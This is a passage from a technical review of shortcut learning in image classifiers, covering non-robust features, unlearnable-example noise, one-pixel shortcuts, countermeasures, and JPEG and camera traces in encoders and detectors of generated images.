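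L(target network, x′, t) + average of L(reference network, x′, y)

Nakkiran searched for changes that make the target network predict a chosen wrong class while the reference networks still predict the correct one. These changes fooled the target network on 98.6% of images but a newly trained network on only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial changes. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with the new changes. The resulting network learned from the visible animals, scoring 2.5% on correctly labelled test images and 75.9% when the test labels were shifted too.

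Even with ordinary adversarial changes, the faint signals did not always have the stronger effect on the network's answers, and the result depended on how the researcher made the changes. In Nakkiran's repetition with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, the network gave the shifted class for 40.4% of test images and the true class for 23.7%. When the limit was on the total length of the change instead, it gave the shifted class for 27.3% and the true class for 33.2%.

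Nakkiran also built a toy problem with no faint signals. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But once a ResNet-18 had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, pixel changes of 0.01 were enough to change its answer for almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so fitting the wrong labels caused the weakness.

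The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They explained that their claim was that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing bugs will not remove adversarial examples. They had not meant that adversarial examples can never be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They took Nakkiran's result as support, since changes that do not carry over to other networks also teach a new network nothing useful. Eric Wallace had suggested that the new network merely copies the old one through its labels, and they replied that this copying is the transfer of features they had described. If the first network labels green pictures as "frog", a second network trained on those labels will learn the same link and then do better than chance on real frogs.

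The frog example points to a weakness in the claim that the signals are real. A green background, like the grass behind the horses, may stop helping when the pictures come from somewhere else, and the CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the training images. High accuracy on them shows that the faint signals are not accidents of the particular training examples, but they could still be traces of how people took, chose or shrank the photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) is more favourable, describing the signals as useful for predicting the labels of natural data and suggesting that people may miss them because of limited eyesight or an inability to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole picture. It also discusses an experiment in which people did better than chance at guessing which labels a computer had given to adversarial images,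 so some of the signals may not be wholly invisible.

Both kinds are probably present, but the experiments cannot determine in what proportion. The causes are still debated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and so cannot keep them fully separate.

### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

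A signal that somebody has added on purpose raises no such doubt. Nakkiran pointed out that the shifted-label experiment also works as an attack on training data. If an attacker shifts every image slightly towards the next class but keeps its correct label, the network learns to link each label with the faint signals of the class after it. By symmetry with the experiment's result, the network should assign 43.7% of normal test images to the class before the true one, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

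Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to use such changes for protection. A person could add invisible noise to photographs before posting them online, so that a company that collected the photographs could not train a useful network on them. The researchers chose the noise to make the training loss small. For images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, they looked for the noise δᵢ and the network weights w that solve

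min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ [ min over δᵢ of L(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

with no value of δᵢ larger than 8/255. This is a minimisation inside a minimisation. The inner one adjusts the noise on each image so that the current network finds the image easier to classify. The outer one adjusts the network. Adversarial training has a maximisation in the inner position, so the two methods push the noise in opposite directions.

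The computer alternates between training the network for a few steps and improving the noise on all the images, until the error rate falls below a threshold. It has to keep each round of training short, because otherwise the network would learn to classify the pictures themselves, and little error would remain for the noise to remove.

Huang and colleagues made two forms of this error-minimising noise. Sample-wise noise differs from image to image, while class-wise noise is one pattern shared by all the images in a class. They generated both with a ResNet-18 and then trained new networks on the altered data. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on images with sample-wise noise reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images, and one trained with class-wise noise reached 16.42%, compared with almost 95% after normal training. On the first hundred classes of ImageNet, class-wise noise reduced ResNet-18's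 accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%. The noise also worked on architectures that were not used to generate it. A DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise scored 20.25%.

Class-wise noise can do damage without being optimised. Huang and colleagues drew a random pattern for each class, with values between −8/255 and 8/255, and added it to every image in that class. These patterns have a root-mean-square strength of about 4.6 brightness steps, close to the 4/255 pattern that a simple detector could find in the earlier calculation. The deep network also learned to detect them, and its accuracy on clean images rose during the first fifteen or so passes through the data and then collapsed. An engineer could avoid the worst of the damage by stopping training early, which was not possible with error-minimising noise. Random noise drawn separately for each image did not cause a collapse,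 because it is unrelated to the labels.

The protection depends heavily on how many of the images have the noise. With sample-wise noise on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy on clean images was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% when training on the untouched 20% alone. Huang and colleagues concluded that the altered images contribute little to the network and that each owner's data is therefore protected. But as with the partly marked datasets earlier, these accuracies were measured on clean images, so they do not show whether the network also learned to respond to the noise.

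If every training image of one class carries the noise, the network does badly only on that class. When the researchers altered every bird picture, the network misclassified most test birds but did about as well as before on the other nine classes. They also altered the photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,575 people. The trained network recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The noise was much less effective against a system that judges whether two photographs show the same person. That system still worked well on the 50 because it had learned from everyone else's photographs how to compare faces.

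### A linear model can read the noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that sample-wise noise is closely tied to the label. Huang and colleagues had written that it has no explicit correlation with the label, because every image has its own noise, so it was not obvious why it should work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues separated the noise from the images, gave each piece of noise its image's label, and trained a linear model to predict the label from the noise. The model was right on 100% of the error-minimising noise, while the same kind of model was right on 49.9% of clean images.

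These are training accuracies, and a sufficiently flexible model can reach 100% on training data by memorising it. But a linear model with 3,072 inputs cannot fit arbitrary labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, as its 49.9% accuracy on the clean images confirms. The noise patterns must therefore differ between classes in some simple way, even though no two patterns are the same. The same was true of three other methods for making data unlearnable, and of most of the noise patterns from a fourth, on which the linear model scored 91.5%.

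One of these methods used ordinary adversarial changes and left the labels correct, much as Nakkiran had proposed. Huang and colleagues had found that adversarial noise made separately for each image did not stop the network from learning, but Yu and colleagues report that Fowl and colleagues later obtained some of the strongest effects with such noise. So the result depends on details of how the noise is made.

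The linear model was given the noise alone, whereas a network is trained on images with the noise added. To test whether simple noise is enough in that setting, Yu and colleagues generated some without a network. They assigned each class to a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, and turned each point into a faint pattern the size of an image. Generating this noise for ImageNet took seconds, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods. Networks trained on images with this noise did about as badly on clean images as those trained on images with the optimised noise. This result agrees with the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found in artificial data, but here the simple feature is invisible and is added to ordinary photographs.

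### One pixel

Error-minimising noise is faint and covers the whole image. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, instead made a large change to only one of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 training image. They chose one position and one colour for each class, and set the pixel at that position to that colour in every image of the class.

To choose the pixel, they limited each of the three colour channels to 0 or 1. This leaves eight colours, which are black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. With 32 × 32 positions, each class has 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 options, few enough to try them all. For an image x and a candidate colour ξ, let D be the total distance between that colour and the one already at the position:

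D(x) = |x_red − ξ_red| + |x_green − ξ_green| + |x_blue − ξ_blue|

The score of an option is the mean of D over all the images in the class, divided by its variance:

G = mean(D) / variance(D)

The best option changes the pixel a lot, and by about the same amount in every picture. Suppose, for illustration, that the top left corner is usually bright in pictures of aeroplanes. Painting it black gives a mean distance of 2.4 with a variance of 0.1, so its score, the mean divided by the variance, is 24. Another position might have a larger mean of 2.6 but score only 5.2, because some pictures are already dark there and the variance is 0.5. The search uses only the images, without a network, and took about 30 seconds for the whole dataset, compared with about half an hour to make error-minimising noise.

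A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached nearly 100% training accuracy within a few passes through them. It scored 15.56% on clean test images, compared with 94.01% after normal training. Accuracy also fell for other architectures, from 94.10% to 11.45% for a DenseNet-121 and from almost 90% to about 18% for two small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Model size made no consistent difference. Six versions of one architecture, with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights, all scored between 14% and 22%. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 fell from 76.18% to 9.68%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing.

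The effect depended a good deal on the pixel's position and colour. When Wu and colleagues picked both at random for each class, clean accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. Keeping the best position but randomising the colour in each image gave 46.22%, so position alone is a fairly strong cue. Keeping the colour but varying the position gave 85.34%, so colour without a fixed position was much harder for the networks to learn.

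A changed pixel is easy to see and error-minimising noise is not, but the two changes have almost the same maximum size when measured by Euclidean length. The pixel's colour can move across the full range, from 0 to 1, in all three channels, so the length is at most √3, or about 1.73. For noise on a 32 by 32 image, the limit is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. Both changes are far weaker than the pattern that Yang and colleagues needed to put on only one to three images, but they are present in every training image and match the label perfectly.

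Checking the variance of each pixel within a class reveals the changed one. Its colour is exactly the same in every image of the class, so its variance is zero, which would hardly ever happen in thousands of different photographs. A person who only browses the pictures would probably miss the change, and ordinary held-out accuracy would not reveal it either if the test images came from the altered collection.

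The altered images still contain enough information to classify them correctly, since a network trained on clean images scored 99.52% on the one-pixel training images. Yet when Wu and colleagues continued training a ResNet-18 on the one-pixel data after training it on clean CIFAR-10, it also came to rely on the pixel. They connect this reliance with the tendency of gradient descent to stop at a solution near its starting point. When a network trained on the one-pixel data first reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had moved much less from their initial values than those of a network trained on clean data. This explains fairly well why a new network learns the pixel first, but not why a network that already classifies the images correctly would stop using the features it had learned.

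### Moving the marks to other pictures

Low accuracy on clean images shows that a network has failed to learn the animals, but it does not prove that the network learned the changes instead. To test for that, Wu and colleagues added the change from each training image to a different, randomly chosen image and gave the result the label of the image the change came from. A network that predicts this label is relying on the change rather than the picture.

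A ResNet-18 trained on the one-pixel data predicted the class associated with the changed pixel for 72.43% of these shuffled images. One trained on error-minimising noise predicted the class associated with the noise for 48.97%, so about half the time it followed an invisible pattern on a picture of something else. Networks trained on clean images predicted the class associated with the change for only 9.82% and 9.97% of the images, about what guessing would give.

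Wu and colleagues conclude that the pixel is the more effective cue, but their comparison may understate the effect of both. They defined the pixel change as the difference between the new colour and the original, so adding it to another image doesn't usually produce the exact colour the network saw in training. For example, if a grey pixel became white in one image, the same addition turns a dark pixel grey. A network might well follow the correct colour more than 72.43% of the time. The error-minimising noise was fitted to one particular image and may be less effective on another.

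### Countermeasures and their limits

An engineer who suspects that training images contain such a cue can try training methods that hide it. Wu and colleagues tested several. Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and shifts in colour. In their adversarial training, each value in an image could change by up to 8/255. They also made a combined dataset, CIFAR-10-S, in which every image has both the error-minimising noise and the changed pixel. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

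| Training method | Clean data | One pixel | Error-minimising noise | CIFAR-10-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 | 16.67 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 | 24.38 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 | 39.62 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial training | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial training and Cutout | 84.58 | 24.60 | 84.24 | 23.78 |
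| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 | 46.23 |

Adversarial training almost completely cancels the effect of error-minimising noise. It can change each image by up to 8/255, the same limit used to make the noise, so it can erase the noise on any image, and the network learns not to rely on it. The network loses about eleven points of accuracy, as it also does with adversarial training on clean data. Huang and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their own tests, where adversarial training brought accuracy back up to 79%.

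The same opponent can barely change the pixel, because a change of 8/255 moves a white pixel only about 3% of the way to black. Wu and colleagues checked this by limiting the total length of the change instead of the change to each value. Accuracy on the one-pixel data was 43.26% with a limit of 0.5, 50.29% with a limit of 1, and 73.70% with a limit of 2, which is practically the same as the 73.45% for clean data. This is expected, because changing the pixel back takes a length of at most 1.73. But a limit of 2 also lowers accuracy on clean data by twenty points.

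Adversarial training can also increase a network's reliance on a cue that lies outside the set of changes it protects against. With the limit of 8/255, it reduced accuracy on the one-pixel data from 15.56% to 11.08%. The drop was much larger when it was combined with augmentation, from 61.68% to 24.60% for Cutout and from 71.18% to 44.86% for RandAugment. This may be because the pixel is a robust feature against changes within that limit, by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, while many of the faint signals that help to identify real animals are not. Adversarial training discourages the network from using those signals, so it may rely more on the pixel. Adversarially trained networks also tend to do worse on foggy or low-contrast photographs, which suggests that they come to depend more on coarse patterns.

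Augmentation, by contrast, works better against the single pixel than against the noise. Cutout sometimes covers the pixel, and RandAugment can move it or change its colour, so the network has to learn something else from those images. The abstract of the one-pixel paper states that strong augmentation cannot erase the cue, but RandAugment and Cutout together restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 79.70%. Altering more pixels makes the cue harder to remove, but also easier to see. With RandAugment, accuracy fell from 71.18% for one altered pixel to 46.45% for two and 33.51% for four. Error-minimising noise covers the whole picture, and in tests by Huang and colleagues, the best of four augmentation methods reached only 58.51% accuracy against it.

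Wu and colleagues report that adversarial training reaches only 10.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10-S, which combines the changed pixel with error-minimising noise, compared with 83.02% on data with the noise alone. The pixel accounts for nearly all of that difference, since accuracy with the pixel alone is 11.08%. Combining the two makes more difference against augmentation. RandAugment and Cutout bring accuracy up to 79.70% on the one-pixel data but only 33.85% on CIFAR-10-S, because the noise remains when the pixel is hidden. No method in the table exceeds 47% on CIFAR-10-S.

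Noise can also be designed to withstand adversarial training, a known countermeasure. The method of Huang and colleagues minimises the loss over the weights and the noise, and *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds a third level, a maximum over an opponent's changes to the image. The noise has to make the loss small even after the opponent has changed the image to make the loss as large as possible. A later training method might still defeat this noise.

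For people who want to protect their photographs, this is a serious drawback. As Huang and colleagues assume, the owner can add noise only once, before posting the picture, while a company that has collected it can try any training method that researchers invent afterwards. These accuracies date from 2021 and 2022 and come mostly from networks trained from scratch on small images, so they are a poor guide to whether the same noise would work against newer systems. An engineer who instead worries that the training data contains an unknown cue will find it hard to choose a countermeasure, because the right one depends on the cue. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 would repair the damage from the faint noise but increase the damage from the changed pixel.

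## Camera and compression traces in image encoders

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the cues to the images. Ordinary photographs also contain faint, unintended patterns, because each camera and each later processing step changes the pixel values in its own way. These patterns, called metadata traces, stay in the pixels even if someone deletes the file's Exif tags, the written metadata that records the camera and its settings.

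JPEG compression leaves one of the most common traces. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. A quantisation table in the file lists the steps. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which preserve less fine detail. A separate setting, chroma subsampling, determines whether the file stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. People rarely notice the effects of these settings at moderate to high quality.

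### Reading the settings from a representation

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, which other programs use to classify the image or find similar ones. Developers usually train an encoder once on a very large collection of images and then freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 frozen encoders of three types. Supervised encoders had learned to predict ImageNet labels. Vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, had learned to match images with their captions. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINO, had learned without labels or captions, mostly by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same picture.

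The researchers recompressed each ImageNet training image with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random (quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution). They trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the representation alone. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. They ran the same test with three degrees of sharpening and with three image sizes (original, half and double), where guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

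Predictions from the best vision-language encoders were more than 80% accurate for all three properties. Some supervised encoders also did well, and the self-supervised ones generally did worst. The interpolation method, the formula used to compute new pixel values during resizing, was the hardest property to predict, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

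Nobody can change the camera after a picture has been taken, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with Exif tags from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They included at most ten pictures per photographer per month, and no photographer appeared in both the training and the test set. A classifier might still guess the manufacturer from the subject if, for example, owners of one brand photograph more birds, so the researchers covered the central 95% of every image. If the 95% refers to area, this leaves a frame about three pixels wide on a 224 by 224 picture. With the images covered, the encoders could no longer identify ImageNet objects.

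Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be 11.11% accurate. Accuracy exceeded 20% with every vision-language encoder and 30% with some. These figures are much lower than those for compression, but the frame contains very little information. Accuracy was higher when the whole picture was visible, which suggests that the choice of camera correlates with the subject. An encoder could learn a spurious association from that correlation.

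### When the trace outweighs the subject

A representation could contain a trace that doesn't affect any later task. To test this, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the most common label among the ten training images with the most similar representations. They changed the compression of the training images to suit each test image. For example, if the test image is a dog saved at quality 75, one set-up has all the training dogs at quality 75 and all other training images at quality 95. In the other set-up, the two qualities are swapped for the training images. If compression did not affect the representations, accuracy would be the same in both.

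The results differed considerably for some encoders. JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation made almost no difference. Vision-language encoders were the most affected and self-supervised encoders the least. These are extreme cases, since each test image requires a separate, specially prepared training set.

A more common robustness test gives all the training images one setting and all the test images another. In this test, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when every image had the same setting. Presumably, the mismatch moves the test image away from all the training images by a similar amount, so their order of similarity hardly changes. A trace matters much more when it increases the similarity of some training images more than others, and this test cannot detect that effect.

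To study camera traces, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Almost all the phones dated from 2018 or later and the cameras from 2014 or earlier. They took both photos from the same angle, without flash. The task is to use one photo as a query and find its partner in a collection.

Suppose the query is a phone picture of a teapot and the correct answer is the older camera's picture of that teapot. In the "different" set-up, all the wrong answers also come from older cameras, so the kind of camera does not help to identify the correct one. In the "same" set-up, all the wrong answers come from phones, so only the wrong answers share the query's kind of camera. The measure is recall at 1, the share of queries for which the correct picture ranks first.

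Every encoder did worse in the "same" set-up, and the vision-language encoders lost the most. One encoder's recall fell from near-perfect in the "different" set-up to below 0.85 in the "same" set-up. For more than one query in seven, it ranked a picture of something else, taken with the same kind of camera as the query, above the other picture of the query's object.

This result is weaker evidence than the JPEG result that encoders respond to invisible traces. Photos from recent phones and older cameras can also differ visibly in colour, contrast and how much of the scene is in focus, and the encoders may have responded to those differences.

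### Measuring the link between settings and subjects

In August 2026, many of the same researchers proposed a cause in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They argue that encoders learn the traces because certain subjects tend to appear with certain camera and compression settings in the training data. If so, training would favour the traces for the same reason it favours other simple features.

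To measure how closely two sets of categories are linked, they used Cramér's V. For JPEG settings and ImageNet classes, it is

V = √( χ² / (N × (m − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over every combination of class and setting. "Observed" is the number of images with that combination, and "expected" is the number there would be if the setting were independent of the class. N is the number of images, and m is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. V is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the class completely determines the setting.

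V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,800. Both values are small, and part of each is due to chance. Even if settings were independent of classes, random variation would make V² about equal to the number of classes divided by the number of images. V would then be about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million images, and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million. Correcting for this would lower both measured values by about a fifth, and the value for ImageNet-21k would still be higher.

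Stojnić and colleagues then compared networks of four architectures trained on each dataset. The networks trained on ImageNet-21k consistently contained more information about processing and camera settings, and the settings interfered more with their recognition of objects. This fits the hypothesis, but the two datasets also differ in size and in how finely they divide the classes, and the training methods were not identical.

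### Tying compression to the class

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG labels by combining eleven quality levels between 75 and 95 with two kinds of chroma subsampling, and randomly assigned one label to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training image, using the label of its class with probability p and a random label otherwise. If all 22 labels are equally common, V equals p, so the researchers can set the strength of the link directly by choosing p.

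About 45 classes share each compression label, so the label alone cannot identify a class. But it rules out the other 950 or so, which makes it useful when combined with the content of the picture.

ResNet-50 networks trained on these images encoded the JPEG setting more strongly as p rose. At p = 0, a linear classifier could predict the setting only slightly better than by guessing. The setting also interfered more with object recognition at higher p. On the original test images, a weak link caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, but stronger links caused increasing losses. On test images compressed according to the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose, so an engineer who tested the network on held-out images from the same collection would conclude that it had improved.

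Two vision transformers behaved the same way, as did networks trained on images that the researchers had resized instead of recompressed. When Stojnić and colleagues gave some classes a fixed label and the rest random labels, the effect seemed stronger than when they tied only some of the images in every class to a label.

Random recompression is also a form of data augmentation, which complicates the interpretation. At p = 0, every class contains all 22 settings, so the network may learn to disregard compression because of this variety as well as the absence of a link. As p rises, the link becomes stronger and the variety within each class shrinks. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because at p = 20% most images still have a random setting, yet the network encoded compression more strongly than one trained on the original photographs.

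In another experiment, they trained a network on images that Stable Diffusion had generated for the ImageNet classes. All the images were saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting, so the setting did not vary and could not be linked to class. A linear classifier could still predict an image's JPEG setting from the network's representations with 29.9% accuracy, and the amount of resizing with 61.6%. These accuracies were similar to those for a network trained on real photographs.

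Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had reproduced the traces found in its own training pictures, including their links to particular subjects. A simpler possibility is that the network relies on fine detail such as fur to recognise animals. Compression alters fine detail, so such a network will respond to it even if the training data contains no link between compression and subject. If so, links in the data strengthen the sensitivity but are not its only source. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

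### Camera settings in captioned images

The researchers also tested camera traces, using part of LAION, a collection of web images and captions widely used to train vision-language encoders. About 40 million images in the version they used have Exif tags. They grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found clear links between topics and camera settings. For example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

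They made three training sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, in which V between topics and camera settings was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet, which are for JPEG settings and classes.

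The photo pairs gave the clearest result. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest links consistently showed a larger gap between the "same" and "different" set-ups, while those trained on the set with the weakest links tended to show a smaller one. Encoders recognized ImageNet objects best after training on the weakest links and worst after training on the strongest, but the selection may also have made some sets more varied than others, which could affect recognition.

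The researchers describe their results for predicting camera settings from the representations as "less conclusive". They consider interference with object recognition the more important sign of sensitivity, which is reasonable because interference can cause errors. But they hypothesize that links in the data make encoders store the traces, and prediction is the direct test of storage. It therefore remains unconfirmed that encoders store traces of camera settings.

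### Removing the traces

Self-supervised encoders are usually trained with heavy augmentation, which may explain why they are less sensitive. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a vision-language encoder with and without random colour jitter (shifts in brightness and colour), blurring and conversion to greyscale. With these augmentations, the encoder held much less information about processing, and processing interfered much less with object recognition. Camera settings also became harder to predict, but less consistently. A lack of augmentation cannot be the only cause, because SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, was trained without such heavy augmentation and still holds less information about JPEG settings than some others.

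Stojnić and colleagues found that the same combination reduced the sensitivity of a ResNet-50 to both processing and camera traces. Blurring alone mainly helped with processing. These methods require training the encoder again, which is expensive for a large one, so the researchers also developed a correction for encoders that already exist. It adds one linear layer that transforms the representation, and training alternates between two steps:

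1. A linear classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed representation, while the new layer stays fixed.
2. The classifier stays fixed and the new layer changes so that the classifier's prediction becomes as uncertain as possible. The layer also learns to push apart images with the same JPEG setting and to keep each representation close to the original.

Each step lasts ten passes through the data, and the researchers repeated the pair ten times. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. "Interference" is the gap in percentage points between the two set-ups of the corresponding test, so zero would mean the trace has no effect.

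| Measure | Guessing | Unchanged | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting predicted (%) | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
| Resizing predicted (%) | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 |
| Camera make predicted (%) | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Aperture predicted (%) | 5.9 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Interference from JPEG | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
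| Interference from resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Object recognition (%) | – | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera. In the controlled experiment, tying classes to JPEG labels had also made resizing, camera make and aperture easier to predict. Networks therefore seem to pick up a general sensitivity to low-level traces. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which found that suppressing one shortcut strengthened others. Adversarial training had a similar side effect in the one-pixel experiments. Whether a remedy spreads to other cues probably depends on how similar the cues are.

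Neither method removed the traces completely. The test also uses a linear classifier, the kind the new layer was trained against, so a more flexible classifier might recover more. According to the abstract, mitigation does not sacrifice performance. For the large released encoders, the linear layer left object recognition unchanged or slightly better, but for this ResNet-50, each method lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

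Augmentation also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on unusual test images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The researchers attribute such gains to reduced reliance on traces, but training on greyscale pictures would help with black-and-white sketches anyway. Gains from the linear layer are better evidence for this explanation because the layer changes only the representation. The layer often helped the most sensitive encoders but sometimes made less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, slightly worse.

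### An advantage in detecting generated images

Sensitivity to traces can also be useful. A program that separates generated images from photographs needs low-level signals because the content may look convincing. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that frozen CLIP representations work well for this. Stojnić and colleagues repeated their nearest-neighbour test with the ResNet-50s from the controlled experiment, and the networks trained with strong links between JPEG settings and classes detected generated images better. The network trained on the original ImageNet was a weak baseline, averaging only 57.3% over 19 sets of generated images.

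The test images raise a more serious doubt. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that the real images Ojha and colleagues collected are JPEG files, while the generated ones are PNG files, which lose no detail. An encoder that detects JPEG compression well could tell many of the real images from the generated ones without detecting any trace left by a generator.

Grommelt and colleagues found the same difference in several other datasets and studied it in GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. Most of the photographs have JPEG quality 96, and the generated pictures are uncompressed. They trained a ResNet-50 detector on each generator's pictures. When they compressed generated test images, even at quality 95, the detectors classified many more of them as real.

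Grommelt and colleagues took a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney and tested it on real photographs of faces stored as PNG files. It classified 80.45% of them as real, 94.84% after compression at quality 95, and 100% after compression at quality 60. Real photographs have no signs of generation for compression to destroy, so the detector was using compression itself as evidence that a picture was real.

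They then trained new detectors on photographs of quality 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. Averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.91% to 67.17%. Under stronger compression, at quality 60, it rose only from 50.58% to 55.07%, still close to chance.

Image size was another cue, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while photographs vary. For three generators, the researchers matched both size and compression. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74%. The gain came mostly from matching size, since matching compression alone had improved transfer between generators only marginally. After this matching, accuracy fell by about seven points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion pictures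 and tested on Wukong pictures. The two generators have the same output size, which had probably inflated the earlier score.

### Attempts to build unbiased detectors

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to at least 2013, before modern image generators, when researchers noticed that the forged and untouched pictures in a dataset had different JPEG quality. A common remedy is to compress training images at random, but Grommelt and colleagues point out that this leaves a difference, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once.

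To train a detector of generated images, Guillaro and colleagues made each fake from a real photograph, using Stable Diffusion to produce a new version with the same content. This detector averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for one trained on fakes generated from written descriptions of the photographs. Adding fakes with altered objects and backgrounds raised accuracy to 96.4%. All these detectors were trained with random compression, so the gains come from matching and varying the content as well as from any closer match in format.

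Making fakes from photographs can reintroduce the compression cue in another form. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that a generator's reconstruction of a photograph contains more fine detail than the photograph, probably because JPEG compression had removed some from the original. One existing detector caught 93% of these reconstructions, but far fewer after the researchers removed their finest detail. Removing it may also have removed genuine signs of generation, but the researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. To correct the mismatch, they copy the finest wave patterns from the photograph into its reconstruction and then blend the two images. They report that a detector trained on the resulting images improved by 7.2% on images collected from the web.

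Engineers also need a way to tell whether a finished detector has this problem, and accuracy is a poor guide. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, measure how far a change such as compression moves the detector's score, which is the probability it gives that an image is generated:

score shift = score after the change − score before the change

If a detector treats compression as a cue, compressing images should shift its scores for real and generated images in the same direction, whereas if compression only hides the evidence, the scores for real images should rise towards 0.5 and those for generated images should fall towards it. When Ricker and colleagues trained a detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, compression lowered the average score of real images by 0.489 and that of generated images by 0.571. For a detector trained with random compression of both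 kinds, the average score rose by only 0.077 for real images and fell by only 0.030 for generated ones.

They applied the test to six published detectors, using compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. None was completely unbiased, though the one by Guillaro and colleagues was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression. Another detector, AIDE, had higher average accuracy on one pair of datasets as compression increased, even though its scores moved towards "real", so someone checking only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The test only covers changes that a researcher thinks of and can apply to an existing image.

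Some recent work avoids the compression cue. For *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), the researchers saved every image as a JPEG in the same way. But biased test sets are still in use. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) traces an apparent benefit of compression to the format difference in GenImage. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (September 2026) describes a test collection in which all the real images examined share one quantisation table and all the generated ones share another, so a program could separate them without reading any pixels. The detectors in that paper did much worse on a second collection. They may have failed to adapt to new kinds of image or lost a compression cue they had relied on, and the results fit both explanations.

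## Hospital and scanner traces in medical images

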